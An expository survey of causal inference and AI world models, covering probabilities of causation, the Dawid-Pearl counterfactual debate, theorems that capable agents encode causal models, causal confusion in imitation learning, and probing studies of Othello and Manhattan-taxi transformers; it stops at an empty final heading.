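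Necessity matters in civil courts, where Pearl says a defendant is responsible if, more likely than not, the injury would not have happened without the defendant's action. When nothing confounds exposure and injury, the lower limit on necessity is 1 − 1/RR, where the relative risk RR is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. Necessity is then above one half if the exposure more than doubles the risk, a threshold that Tian and Pearl note courts have often used. But Dawid and Musio point out that a relative risk below 2 doesn't clear the defendant, because necessity can be well above its lower limit.

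Extra knowledge narrows the range. If the drug never harms patients, b is 0 and a is exactly 0.3. Information about the patients can also help. Suppose half of them carry a gene. All carriers recover with the drug and 20% recover without it, while 60% of the others recover with the drug and 80% recover without it. The overall rates are still 80% and 50%, but the drug helps exactly 80% of carriers and at most 20% of the others, so a must be between 0.4 and 0.5. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) obtains tighter limits even from incomplete knowledge of the causal graph.

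Records of what people chose for themselves can also add to the information from a clinical trial. Tian and Pearl invented a lawsuit about a Mr A, who chose to take a painkiller and died. The figures are deaths per 1,000 people.

| | With the drug | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trial with random assignment | 16 | 14 |
| People who chose for themselves | 2 | 28 |

Half of the people in the records chose the drug. According to the trial, 14 in every 1,000 people would die if nobody took it. The half who avoided it died at a rate of 28 per 1,000, which is 14 per 1,000 of the whole population. Those deaths account for the entire trial figure, so none of the people who chose the drug would have died without it, and the drug certainly killed Mr A. Applying the formula 1 − 1/RR to the trial would have put the probability that the drug killed him at only 12.5%. The formula goes wrong here because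 terminally ill patients avoided the drug when they had a choice.

This argument assumes that the trial and the records describe the same population, and that the drug acts the same way on people who choose it as on people who are assigned it. Under those assumptions, the data determine how the people who chose the drug would have fared without it, which is a counterfactual. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) gives a complete account of which counterfactuals experiments can determine when the graph is known.

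### Which questions need counterfactuals

More than three thousand women sued the drug company Pfizer in 2014, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. Dawid and Musio use one of them, Juanita, to distinguish two kinds of causal question. Before she takes the drug, she needs to compare her risk of diabetes with and without it, and interventional probabilities give her both risks. Once she has taken it and developed diabetes, the remaining question is whether the drug caused the diabetes, which requires a counterfactual to answer. The court ruled for Pfizer, holding that nobody had established causation in the individual cases.

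Credit works the same way as blame. A trial can measure how much a training course raises the pass rate on an exam, but whether the course deserves credit for one student's pass is a counterfactual question. Evaluating an untried policy requires only interventions, even if people ask how it would have done last year. Someone choosing next year's policy need only know the average results of the actions it would take.

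Suppose a robot grips a mug with a force of 3 newtons and drops it. Whether 5 newtons would have held it is a counterfactual question, but the engineers mainly want to know whether 5 newtons will hold the mug next time. They can test that by taking many mugs that slipped at 3 newtons and trying each again at 5. The two questions have the same answer if the hidden circumstances, such as how slippery the mug is, don't change between attempts. Tian and Pearl consider this assumption reasonable for physical devices and patients' genes, but less so for economies, which outside shocks keep disturbing.

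Scott Mueller and Pearl have also proposed using counterfactuals to choose treatments. They consider how likely a treatment is to help a patient who would otherwise not recover, and how likely it is to harm one who would. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". They argue that a doctor who wants as many recoveries as possible needs only the two recovery rates, and that any rule leading to different choices will produce fewer recoveries.

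The drug with rates of 80% and 50% illustrates the dispute. Imagine a doctor who thinks that harming one patient is as bad as helping three is good. In mixture A she would prescribe the drug, since it harms nobody. In mixture B she would withhold it, because it harms 20% of patients and helps 50%, and three times 20% is more than 50%. Her patients' recovery rate would then be 50% instead of 80%. She could not learn from any trial which mixture she was dealing with. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) agrees that when the outcome is death, more people will generally die under the counterfactual approach, but adds that the choice of values remains highly subjective. Somebody who thinks it worse to kill a patient than to let one die may accept the extra deaths.

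### Dawid's objection

*Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (Dawid, 2000) objects that nobody can observe a counterfactual outcome or check the assumptions made about it, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. A patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so only one of the two outcomes can be observed. *Causal programming* (Brulé, 2018) calls this the "fundamental problem of causal inference", a phrase from the statistician Paul Holland. Giving the same patient the drug a month later doesn't reveal the missing outcome, because her condition may have changed. The coin models illustrate Dawid's objection, since two researchers with every possible experimental result could give opposite answers about the same toss, each with complete certainty.

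The objection applies to only some claims expressed in counterfactual terms. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) argues that Dawid is right about the joint distribution of the outcomes with and without treatment, but wrong about the two separate distributions. A trial can refute the claim that 80% of patients would recover with the drug. It can refute a claim about how many of those patients would also have recovered without it only if the number falls outside the limits derived above.

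Pearl replied that scientific laws routinely imply claims about unobserved values. Ohm's law, for example, implies what the voltage would have been at 3 amps, and nobody calls that metaphysical. He also argued that Dawid's warning is self-defeating, because a mistaken assumption does no harm if the conclusion has no practical consequences, and any consequences it does have can be tested. On his reading, "the aspirin cured my headache" means that aspirin will probably help the same person next time, which researchers can check by following people through many headaches.

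That reply works when the hidden circumstances last. The resistor keeps its resistance, so anyone can turn the current up to 3 amps and see what happens. If the hidden coin U stays on the table after one toss, an experimenter can set X to 1 and then to 0, and see which model is right from whether Y changes. But if U is tossed again every time, repeating the experiment can't settle the question. Practical consequences don't always provide a test either. A verdict against a drug company can cost it millions, even though later events may never show whether the patient would have lived.

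In 2000, Dawid called counterfactuals unnecessary for inferring the effects of actions, but he did not reject them altogether. Pearl noted that Dawid considered it valid and important to ask whether aspirin had cured a particular headache. With Musio, Dawid argues that finding the cause of a particular outcome requires counterfactuals. "I haven't been able to escape counterfactuals, which annoys me," he said in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023). He and Musio still think the answers partly depend on what one chooses to hold fixed. For example, several American states sued tobacco companies for the extra health costs that resulted from their silence about the dangers of smoking. Had the companies spoken up, many smokers would have quit and lived longer, which might have raised the cost of their care. The states' claim therefore seems to require imagining a world where people were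 healthier but lived only as long as they actually did, even though the companies' silence affected how long they lived.

Pearl assumes that real hidden variables always determine the outcome, whereas Dawid doubts that they always exist. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, agrees with Dawid on this but argues that counterfactuals still have definite probabilities without such variables. If a model includes every cause and the outcome is still partly random, Beckers proposes treating the outcomes with and without the treatment as independent. For the drug, the share of patients it helps would then be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, a single number within the earlier limits. If there were no hidden coin and Y were random, Y would have had an even chance of being 1 had X been 0, which differs from both models' answers.

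The difficulty is knowing that the list of causes is complete. Beckers suggests that this is most realistic for systems people have built, such as computer programs. With a simulator, an engineer can even check some counterfactuals directly by saving the random numbers from one run, changing a single action and running the program again with the same numbers, provided that each number still goes to the same event.

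## What an agent's competence proves about its model

Nobody writes a trained agent's equations the way engineers write a simulator's, but we can observe its behavior. If the agent keeps making good decisions when its environment changes, that might be evidence that it has a causal model of that environment. The causal hierarchy theorem limits what a learner can infer from observations. Several newer theorems instead show what an agent must have learned, given how well it performs.

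The idea is at least as old as the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The title is stronger than the theorem. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), Conant and Ashby proved only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, which always gives the same response to the same state. Such a policy counts as a model because it assigns an action to each state, even if the action is always the same. For example, if a greenhouse's temperature is steadiest with the window shut in all weathers, a regulator that always keeps it shut is perfect, but its policy contains no information about the weather.

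### Reading a model off decisions

A constant policy fails the test that Richens and Everitt (2024) set for agents in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. The agent must have low regret, meaning that its decisions are nearly as good as the best possible ones, after any "local" intervention on its environment. A local intervention changes a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, such as fixing its value, adding two to it or turning every yes into a no. The agent must also have low regret under mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision tasks that meet a few conditions, an observer who knows what the agent wants and sees only its decisions can recover the causal graph of its environment and the probabilities that go with it.

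The boat owner, who can pay £15 to tie up her boat or risk £40 of storm damage, can illustrate the proof. On ordinary days, the pressure model and the needle model give her the same advice, so her decisions don't reveal which of them is true. Suppose, however, that she has to decide without seeing the barometer or the sky, but knows that somebody has interfered with one of them. With probability q they pushed the needle down, and with probability 1 − q they used some marvellous machine to prevent any storm that day. If s is the chance of a storm after a push, the average damage to an untied boat is 40qs pounds. She should tie it up if this is more than 15, so her decision switches at

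q = 15 / (40s)

The best decision switches at q = 0.75 if the pressure model is true (s = 0.5) and at q = 0.51 if the needle model is true (s = 0.74). The observer varies q, finds where the agent's decision changes, and solves for s.

The observer then asks what she would do if somebody might have held the needle up. If the pressure model is true, she switches at 0.75 again. If the needle model is true, the expected damage with the needle held up is only £10.40, so she would leave the boat untied anyway. The observer therefore has to mix this intervention with one that guarantees a storm. She then switches at q = 0.84, which gives s = 0.26. The barometer affects the weather if s depends on whether somebody pushed the needle down or held it up.

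The general proof works backwards from the utility, the quantity the agent tries to maximise. The observer first learns the probabilities for the variables that affect the utility directly, then uses them to learn the probabilities for the causes of those variables. To find a variable's direct causes, the observer holds all the others fixed, changes one at a time and checks whether the variable's probabilities change. The recovered graph includes every variable that influences the utility, even those the agent never observes. The variables it does observe are included because they influence the utility through its decision. The boat owner normally reads the barometer, so the observer can also work out how reliably it follows the pressure.

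Good decisions determine the effects of all interventions on all the variables in the recovered graph, not just on the utility. Knowing all the best decisions is therefore as informative as knowing all the experimental results.

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also prove a version for imperfect ones. When regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it. Suppose the boat owner's decisions may cost her up to £2 more, on average, than the best ones. She then switches somewhere between 0.65 and 0.85 if the pressure model is true, and between 0.44 and 0.57 if the needle model is true, so an observer can still tell the two apart. If her decisions may cost up to £4 more, the ranges are 0.55 to 0.95 and 0.37 to 0.64, and a switch at 0.6 would fit either model. In general, the observer may miss arrows that stand for weak effects, but won't add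 any that don't exist.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with the correct causal model can calculate the best decision after any intervention, for any goal that depends on the model's variables. If the model is slightly wrong, the regret is roughly proportional to its error. Learning to decide well under all these interventions therefore requires the same information as learning the causal model.

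Richens and Everitt tested the recovery procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. The simulated agent chose at random whenever its worse option was within the allowed regret. When the allowed regret was 30% of the difference in value between the two options before any intervention, the procedure still found the right direction of causation in about 90% of environments, while a random guess would be right in half. This is good evidence that the procedure tolerates agents that make mistakes. But they calculated the agents' decisions from the true model, so the experiment doesn't show whether training produces agents that are robust enough.

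### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem requires that a decision may affect the utility directly, but not through any other variable in the environment. The boat owner's decision meets this condition because tying up her boat can't change the weather. Classifying a photograph usually meets it too, but steering a car doesn't, and neither do most reinforcement learning tasks. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended, because the condition mainly simplifies the proofs.

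The best decision must also depend on what the environment is like. If tying up the boat were free, the owner would do it every day, and her decisions would be as uninformative as the nail in the greenhouse. "Almost all" means the same as in the hierarchy theorem, so exceptions are possible. For example, an agent that cares only about the average payoff can ignore a variable that changes how widely the payoff varies but not its average.

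The most demanding condition is that the agent must do well under interventions on all the variables, which have to include every common cause. For the boat owner, that means interventions on the air pressure as well as the needle and the storm. She knows which intervention, or mixture of interventions, has taken place. Richens and Everitt point out that this makes her task easier, so an agent that adapts to changes without being told must contain at least as much information. They don't cover changes that add new variables to the environment or that select which cases the agent sees.

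### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues prove that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals has a policy that encodes a predictive model, whatever its design or training. This includes model-free agents that are capable enough, even though they don't predict the next state. Model-free agents seem to support the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from agents that react to it without building an explicit representation.

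In this setting, the agent sees the complete state of an environment with finitely many states. The current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. The depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The failure rate δ limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible policy. If that policy would reach a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.25 must reach it with probability at least 0.6.

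To see how goals can reveal probabilities, imagine a robot that throws rings at a peg. An observer wants to know P, the chance that a throw lands on the peg, but can see only which of two buttons the robot presses before it starts. The robot meets its goal if it presses the red button and then lands at most k of 25 rings, or presses the green button and then lands more than k. It can't improve its throws, so it should press the button for whichever result is more likely. That is green for small k and red for large k. The switch comes near the robot's typical number of hits, so the observer can estimate P by dividing the value of k at the switch by 25.

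Each throw involves two sub-goals, one for making it and one for the result, and the button adds another. The goal with 25 throws therefore has depth 51. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P = 0.5 and δ = 0, the error is at most √(0.5 / 50) = 0.1 at depth 51 and √(0.5 / 200) = 0.05 at depth 201. These limits correspond to one standard deviation in the number of hits, which is 2.5 hits in 25 throws and 5 in 100. A perfect agent's error is below these limits because it switches at the median, which is within one hit of the average, so its error at depth 51 is at most 0.04.

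The bound is more surprising for bad agents. With δ = 0.9, an agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible policy, yet at depth 2,001 the error is still at most 0.05. The bound is less useful for rare events. If P is 0.01, the error allowed at depth 201 is also about 0.01, so an adequate agent could behave as if the event never happened, which could matter a good deal if the event is an accident.

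An agent with only immediate goals doesn't need a model of this kind. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on goals that must be achieved straight after the first action puts no limits on what the transition probabilities could be. Such an agent needs to know only which action is best for each target. If the robot has two equally accurate arms and a single throw, either arm is the best choice, so we can't infer from its choice whether the ring lands 1% of the time or 99%.

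Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of data, from 500 to 10,000 random steps, and then estimated every transition probability from the agents' choices. The table gives the average error for some combinations.

| Depth setting used in the questions | Agents trained on 500 steps | Agents trained on 10,000 steps |
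|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Deeper questions soon stop helping, presumably because the remaining errors are the agents' own. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. Performing well on average seems to be enough in practice, at least in a small environment. However, the agents were model-based. Each one learned an explicit model and planned with it, and the procedure recovered that model from outside. The experiment would have answered Brooks more strongly with model-free agents.

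### New goals and changed environments

The two theorems are about different kinds of flexibility in agents. An agent that can handle new goals needs a transition model, while one that can handle changed environments also needs to know the direction of causation between variables that occur together.

Suppose a robot can press a switch in a boiler room. Eight times out of ten, a pump and a warning lamp both come on a minute later, and otherwise neither does. These probabilities are all the robot needs to plan for any goal involving the switch, the pump and the lamp. But they don't determine whether the pump turns on the lamp or the lamp's circuit turns on the pump. If somebody removes the bulb, the pump will still start in the first case but not in the second. To keep the boiler room running after such changes, the robot has to know which one turns on the other.

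Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. They suggest that agents may have an equivalent of Pearl's levels, with different abilities requiring different amounts of causal knowledge. The transition model already includes some of that knowledge, because it gives the effects of the agent's own actions. Nayebi points out that if choosing an action amounts to an intervention, the recovered transition probabilities are interventional, with an extra error term if it only approximates one. These probabilities still don't determine counterfactuals, as Nayebi's coin example showed.

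### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that agents never choose at random and always see the complete state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes both assumptions. It extends the proof to agents that randomise, provided that their failure rate is below one half. The proof needs this limit because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the red and green buttons can succeed at least half as often as the best policy, even though we can't infer anything about P from its choices.

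Cifuentes also finds much simpler goals that serve the same purpose for agents that don't randomise. The ring-throwing robot could choose between landing r rings in a row and missing once, which have probabilities Pʳ and 1 − P. If a perfect agent chooses seven hits over one miss, but one miss over eight hits, P must be between 0.797 and 0.812. With goals like these, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, instead of 1/√n.

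The extension to hidden states is odder, because the agent's first choice can reveal the probabilities of transitions between states even if every state looks the same to it. After that choice, the best policy in Cifuentes's proof moves at random until it has made the required number of attempts, and the agent may reach the goal without ever knowing it has. Cifuentes notes that this result depends on stating the goals in terms of the hidden states and not penalizing the agent for taking longer. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a perfect agent might not need to know anything about the underlying states.

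Nayebi avoids this oddity by asking agents to bet on future observations. In one kind of bet, the agent reports whether it expects some event to follow a given series of actions. If the event has probability 0.8, the best bet wins 80% of the time and the wrong one 20%. If an agent makes the wrong bet with probability w, its regret, the fraction by which it falls short of the best success rate, is 0.75w. Average regret of 3% on bets like this means the agent bets wrongly only 4% of the time. Nayebi needs low regret only on average over the tests, which is much easier to check than low regret on every test.

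Simple bets show whether a probability is above or below one half, but not necessarily its value. A perfect agent bets on a storm whether its chance is 0.6 or 0.9, and Nayebi constructs two environments in which all the best bets are the same although the probabilities differ. To estimate the value, we can let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. Suppose ten lotteries have winning chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. If the chance of a storm is 0.74, a perfect agent prefers betting on the storm to seven of the ten lotteries, so the estimate is 0.7. More lotteries give a more precise estimate.

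Nayebi also proves that such agents need a memory. Suppose the sea looks calm now, but the chance of a storm is 0.8 if the barometer fell an hour ago and 0.2 if it rose. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases has to bet the same way in both, so its average regret is at least 37.5% when the two cases are equally common. An agent with less regret must remember something about what the barometer did. But the agent only needs to remember differences that the tests depend on, so it could forget about the barometer if none of the bets involved storms.

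Most practical tasks involve only a small part of the world, so a partial model may be enough. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves that agents that can carry out language instructions across different tasks must have predictive models of the states and actions relevant to those instructions. In tabletop robot tasks, a planner using partial models searched fewer options and earned higher rewards than one using full world models.

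### What follows for real agents

Suppose the boat owner has never thought about the weather but owns an enormous book that lists the best decision for every mixture of interventions. Her decisions would pass Richens and Everitt's test, and an observer could recover the true causal model from them, although she never calculates the chance of a storm and the book doesn't give it. The model would be explicit only in the observer's reconstruction. Richens and Everitt claim that the agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, which is true of the book. Similarly, Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows that a policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

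The objection is right about how the information is stored, but whoever compiled the book still had to get it from somewhere. A network of limited size can't have a separate entry for each of infinitely many mixtures, so it must use a more compact method. That method might well resemble a causal graph, but the theorems don't establish that it does, so one would have to look inside the network to find out.

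The newer theorems' requirement of competence also answers the objection that an observer can attribute beliefs to almost any behaviour. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if they were maximising expected utility according to some set of probabilities. Those probabilities may be quite wrong about the world. If an owner wrongly believes the needle model, she will switch at 0.51, and the observer will calculate a storm chance of 0.74, which is what she believes. But when q is 0.6, she pays £15 to avoid an average of £12 of damage, and an agent with low enough regret can't keep doing that.

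The condition that the agent copes with every local intervention is harder to defend, because real agents meet few of them. If people only ever push the needle down, the boat owner should tie up her boat under either model, because the expected damage is £20 or £29.60. The models lead to different decisions only when somebody holds the needle up, and even then her decision shows only whether the chance of a storm is above or below 37.5%. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model, but how much they have learned depends on which changes they can handle.

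To apply either theorem to an agent, someone must first establish that its regret is low across the relevant interventions or goals. Success on a list of familiar tasks, however impressive, doesn't establish that. For causal models, the condition is already close to the conclusion. Richens and colleagues make a similar point about research that looks for models inside networks, warning that assuming an agent behaves well under interventions is "tantamount to assuming the agent has a causal world model to begin with". The 2024 theorem adds that good decisions about a single goal are enough to determine the whole causal graph. Failure doesn't prove that an agent lacks an accurate model, since it may have one and plan badly with it.

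The theorem may be more useful as a limit on training. Richens and Everitt point out that if a training method guarantees low regret after all local interventions, the training data and the method's built-in assumptions must together identify the causal graph. The clerk's records don't identify it, so an owner who has learned only from them doesn't know whether to switch at 0.75 or 0.51. The best compromise is to switch at about 0.60, which can cost her up to £2.90 more than the best decision under either model.

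## Networks trained in worlds whose laws are known

A network that predicts well may still have learned the wrong model of its world, and the error may not show until someone intervenes in that world. To look for such errors, researchers train networks in small artificial worlds, such as board games, street maps and simulated solar systems, and then test them in situations where the true laws and other good predictors give different answers. Because the researchers know the laws, they can work out the correct result of any intervention and compare it with the network's answer. These worlds are tiny, however, so a result about a network trained only on taxi routes may not hold for one trained on most of the internet.

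### Braking because the brake light is on

Suppose a network learns to drive by imitating a human driver, from recordings with ten pictures a second. Each picture shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on one picture after the driver presses the brake. When a pedestrian steps out, the driver brakes for two seconds, or 20 pictures. The rule "brake if the light is on" starts and stops braking one picture late but otherwise matches the driver, so over 1,000 pictures with one such stop, it is right 99.8% of the time. If the network drives by this rule, the car never brakes, because the light is off at the start and comes on only after the brake is pressed.

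*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by imitating a human, using pictures that include a dashboard light. The light comes on when the driver brakes, but the network treats it as the cause of braking. A network trained on the same pictures with the dashboard covered has to respond to pedestrians instead, and it drives well, while the first network drives worse despite having more information. An intervention would reveal the first network's mistake, because switching the light on by hand would not make the human driver brake.

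This differs from self-delusion, in which the expert knows something that the imitator can't see. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the road hazard as a hidden cause of both the driver's braking and the light turning on. But in the original example the pedestrian is in the picture, so a network that used the right part of it would have all the information it needed.

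To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues gave imitators the expert's previous action in two standard control problems and three Atari games. In the games, the previous action appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. Networks that received the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or never matched them. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves in held-out games better than the other networks, but scored lower when they played. Dequan Wang and colleagues had seen a similar result in a driving simulator, where they trained one network with the car's past positions and one without. The first had a lower error on held-out driving (0.834 against 0.989), but it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. Held-out recordings can't reveal this kind of mistake, because the expert was in control in those too.

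As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues proposed letting the imitator experiment. They trained a network that could act on any chosen subset of its inputs and ignore the rest, so each subset represented a hypothesis about what the expert responded to. Then they ran the network with different subsets and kept the inputs that went with high scores. Thirty inputs have about a billion subsets, but they assumed that each input adds to the score separately, so they could estimate its contribution by linear regression from a few trials. On the two control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to find the true causes. In Pong, the method kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the printed number.

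Nobody seems to have found a general solution since then. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls the problem a "standing hazard" of imitation learning and lists newer cases, such as robots that tie their movements to the camera angle and ignore their instructions. Engineers have needed either a separate fix for each case or an expert who answers questions throughout training. Researchers also disagree about the cause. Some blame covariate shift, meaning the imitator's own actions take it into situations that the expert's recordings don't cover. That explanation is compatible with the network having learned the wrong rule, because the shift exposes the wrong rule, and a network that responded to the pedestrian would still work under the same shift.

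### Learning to experiment

In that remedy, the researchers planned the experiments. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a network could learn to plan its own. Each round used a new causal graph with five numerical variables. Each variable was the sum of its direct causes, some with their signs reversed, plus a little noise. One variable without causes was always hidden, so it could act as an unseen common cause. For four steps, the network set a variable of its choice to 5 and saw the values of the other visible variables. Then the experimenters set one variable to −5, and the network had to pick the variable with the highest value. Its reward was the value of the variable it picked.

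To do this well, it had to distinguish observing a variable's value from setting it. If A normally pushes B down, A is probably high when B is observed at −5, but setting B to −5 is no evidence that A is high.

There are 59,049 possible graphs of this kind. The network trained on most of them by trial and error, without being given a formula for causal inference. Dasgupta and colleagues then froze its weights and tested it on 408 graphs structurally different from all those in training. Because its weights couldn't contain the answer for a new graph, the network had to work it out from what it saw during the round.

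The experimenters also trained networks that could not intervene, only pick a variable and see a case in which it happened to be 5. These networks still earned more than the best possible strategy based on correlations alone, but only in rounds where the forced variable had a cause, which are the rounds where seeing a value differs from setting it. Networks that could intervene clearly outperformed them when a hidden common cause affected the forced variable. In a counterfactual version, the network had to choose the variable that would have been highest in its last experiment if the experimenters had forced a different variable and the noise had been the same. Networks did better with this shared noise than without it, but only when several variables had the same expected value and the noise broke the tie.

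The success of networks that could not intervene is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because every round of training ended with an intervention and the reward depended on its effect. The arrows also always ran from lower-numbered variables to higher-numbered ones, so a network could learn the causal order once and use it for every new graph.

Language models, by contrast, learn mostly from records of what other people did. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network could learn to experiment from such records alone. An expert program set each of five variables in turn, worked out the causal graph, and then took the best action to raise a particular variable. The network was trained only to predict the expert's actions. In all 1,277 graph structures used for training, variable D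 had no direct or indirect effect on variable E. In the test, the network chose its own actions and had to make E as high as possible in graphs where E depended mainly on D.

The network earned close to the maximum reward. Its actions matched the best ones more often than those of simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest E so far or changing the variable most strongly correlated with E. It had learned a procedure of setting every variable, seeing what changed and acting on the result. A network that had only memorised which variables affect which would have left D alone. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the expert experimented only on those. The network tested the right five even when it had not seen that combination before.

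This success depended on both the experiments and the variety of graphs in training. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the experiments from both training and test, or replaced them with passive observation, the reward fell far below its original level. With 428 graphs in training instead of 1,277, the network performed less well with the new link, and with 195 it did poorly.

"Passive" here means that the network did not act during training. Its data still contained many interventions, all visible and labeled. The expert also learned about each graph through experiments that the network could see, so the expert's later choices gave no evidence about anything hidden from the network, which is the condition under which an imitator avoids self-delusion. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn from records of experiments how to discover a causal link it never encountered in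 training. It doesn't show that a network can learn the effects of interventions from records that contain none, which the hierarchy theorem rules out in general.

Explanations can supply information that the actions and rewards lack. In a harder task, the network saw a room of objects as pixels and had to find out whether a unique colour, shape or texture earned the reward. It learned and generalised better when it also had to predict sentences that explained the result of each experiment. Lampinen and colleagues then made recordings in which the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so nothing in the actions or rewards showed which feature mattered. Networks that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and networks that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture.

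They also tried a written version on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. It received four worked examples in which the important feature was always one of two, such as colour or shape. It could then discover by experiment that a third feature, texture, mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

Lampinen and colleagues say that passive learning is not as good as active learning and that confounding is still a problem. They expect models that also train on their own actions to develop more robust strategies. They leave open whether their results extend to environments with feedback loops or with many more variables and possible experiments.

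### A board inside a network

In all these tests, researchers judge a network by its actions, but they can also examine its internal activity. The best-known case is a transformer that Kenneth Li and five co-authors trained on transcripts of Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over any of the opponent's discs that they trap between their own. A transcript lists only the squares played, such as D3, then C5. The network learned to predict legal moves almost without error, although nobody had given it the rules or shown it a board.

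Li's team looked for the board with probes, which are small models trained to read some quantity from a network's internal activity. The probes could identify whether each square was empty, black or white. But the activity could contain this information without it affecting the network's output. To test whether the network used the board, the team altered the activity until the probes read a different board, for example one with a single disc turned over. The network's predictions changed to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced it.

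Probe results need careful interpretation. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that the results for Othello depend on whether one describes discs as black or white, or as belonging to the current player or the opponent. They also cite later work in which an Othello network relied on many separate rules of thumb rather than one coherent calculation.

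Information that a probe can read may also be of little use for planning. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares four versions of a world model on PushT, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. Linear probe scores for the four versions differed by less than 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but planning succeeded 49% of the time with the worst version and 93% of the time with the best.

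### Lost in Manhattan

In 2024 Keyon Vafa and four co-authors reported what looked like a clear case of good prediction without a world model. They trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns. The most accurate network, trained on random routes, chose a legal turn 99% of the time. But when the researchers drew the street map implied by its turns, they got a tangle that looked little like Manhattan. They also forced detours by overriding the network's choice three quarters of the time and sending the taxi away from its destination, which sharply reduced the quality of its turns. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the true map.

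Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activity inside the network trained on random routes and found a highly accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activity with at least 90% accuracy whether the taxi was there. They then "teleported" the taxi by altering the activity to represent an intersection next to the destination, and checked whether the network's next turn would reach the destination from there. To test for streets, they inserted the activity for an intersection, gave the network a turn, and looked at which intersection's activity grew most. The correct next intersection's activity grew most for 77% of streets and was among the top five for 93%.

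The network also has a pattern of activity that represents the direction of the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed this pattern, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

The network fails on detours because it loses track of which intersection the taxi is at. It represents 4,516 intersections as directions in a space with far fewer dimensions, so the directions overlap. The angle between an intersection's direction and the nearest other one averages 48 degrees, so a signal for one intersection also registers for its neighbour at about two thirds of the strength. The true intersection's signal is normally still the strongest, but it weakens when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Noise can then make a wrong intersection's signal stronger. This is often harmless, since intersections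 with similar directions tend to allow the same turns, but sometimes it leads the network to propose a turn into a street that doesn't exist.

Such long, unfinished journeys accounted for 0.1% of positions in training but 5.4% in the test that produced the tangled map. Origins and destinations in that test were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. Forced detours also lead to long, unlikely routes, and 26% of rides with detours included an illegal turn. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the noise from the network's activity, the probability of an illegal turn fell by 63% to 90%, depending on the kind of failure.

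One of the original tests compared two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. If the network represents where the taxi is, a continuation that is likely after one route should also be likely after the other. Many pairs failed. But in all 146 pairs that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, including 94 failures, the network's activity correctly represented both routes as ending at the same place, and the errors arose later, during the continuation.

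The 2024 tests found a real weakness. The taxi goes wrong on a quarter of the rides with forced detours, mainly because the network lacked experience of being far from its destination after a long drive. More street data might fix a bad map, but the map isn't the problem here, and this network needs longer rides in training or a better way of keeping track of its position. Hidden causes can't explain the errors either, because the training routes were random and so the data gave the true effect of each turn.

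### Kepler without Newton

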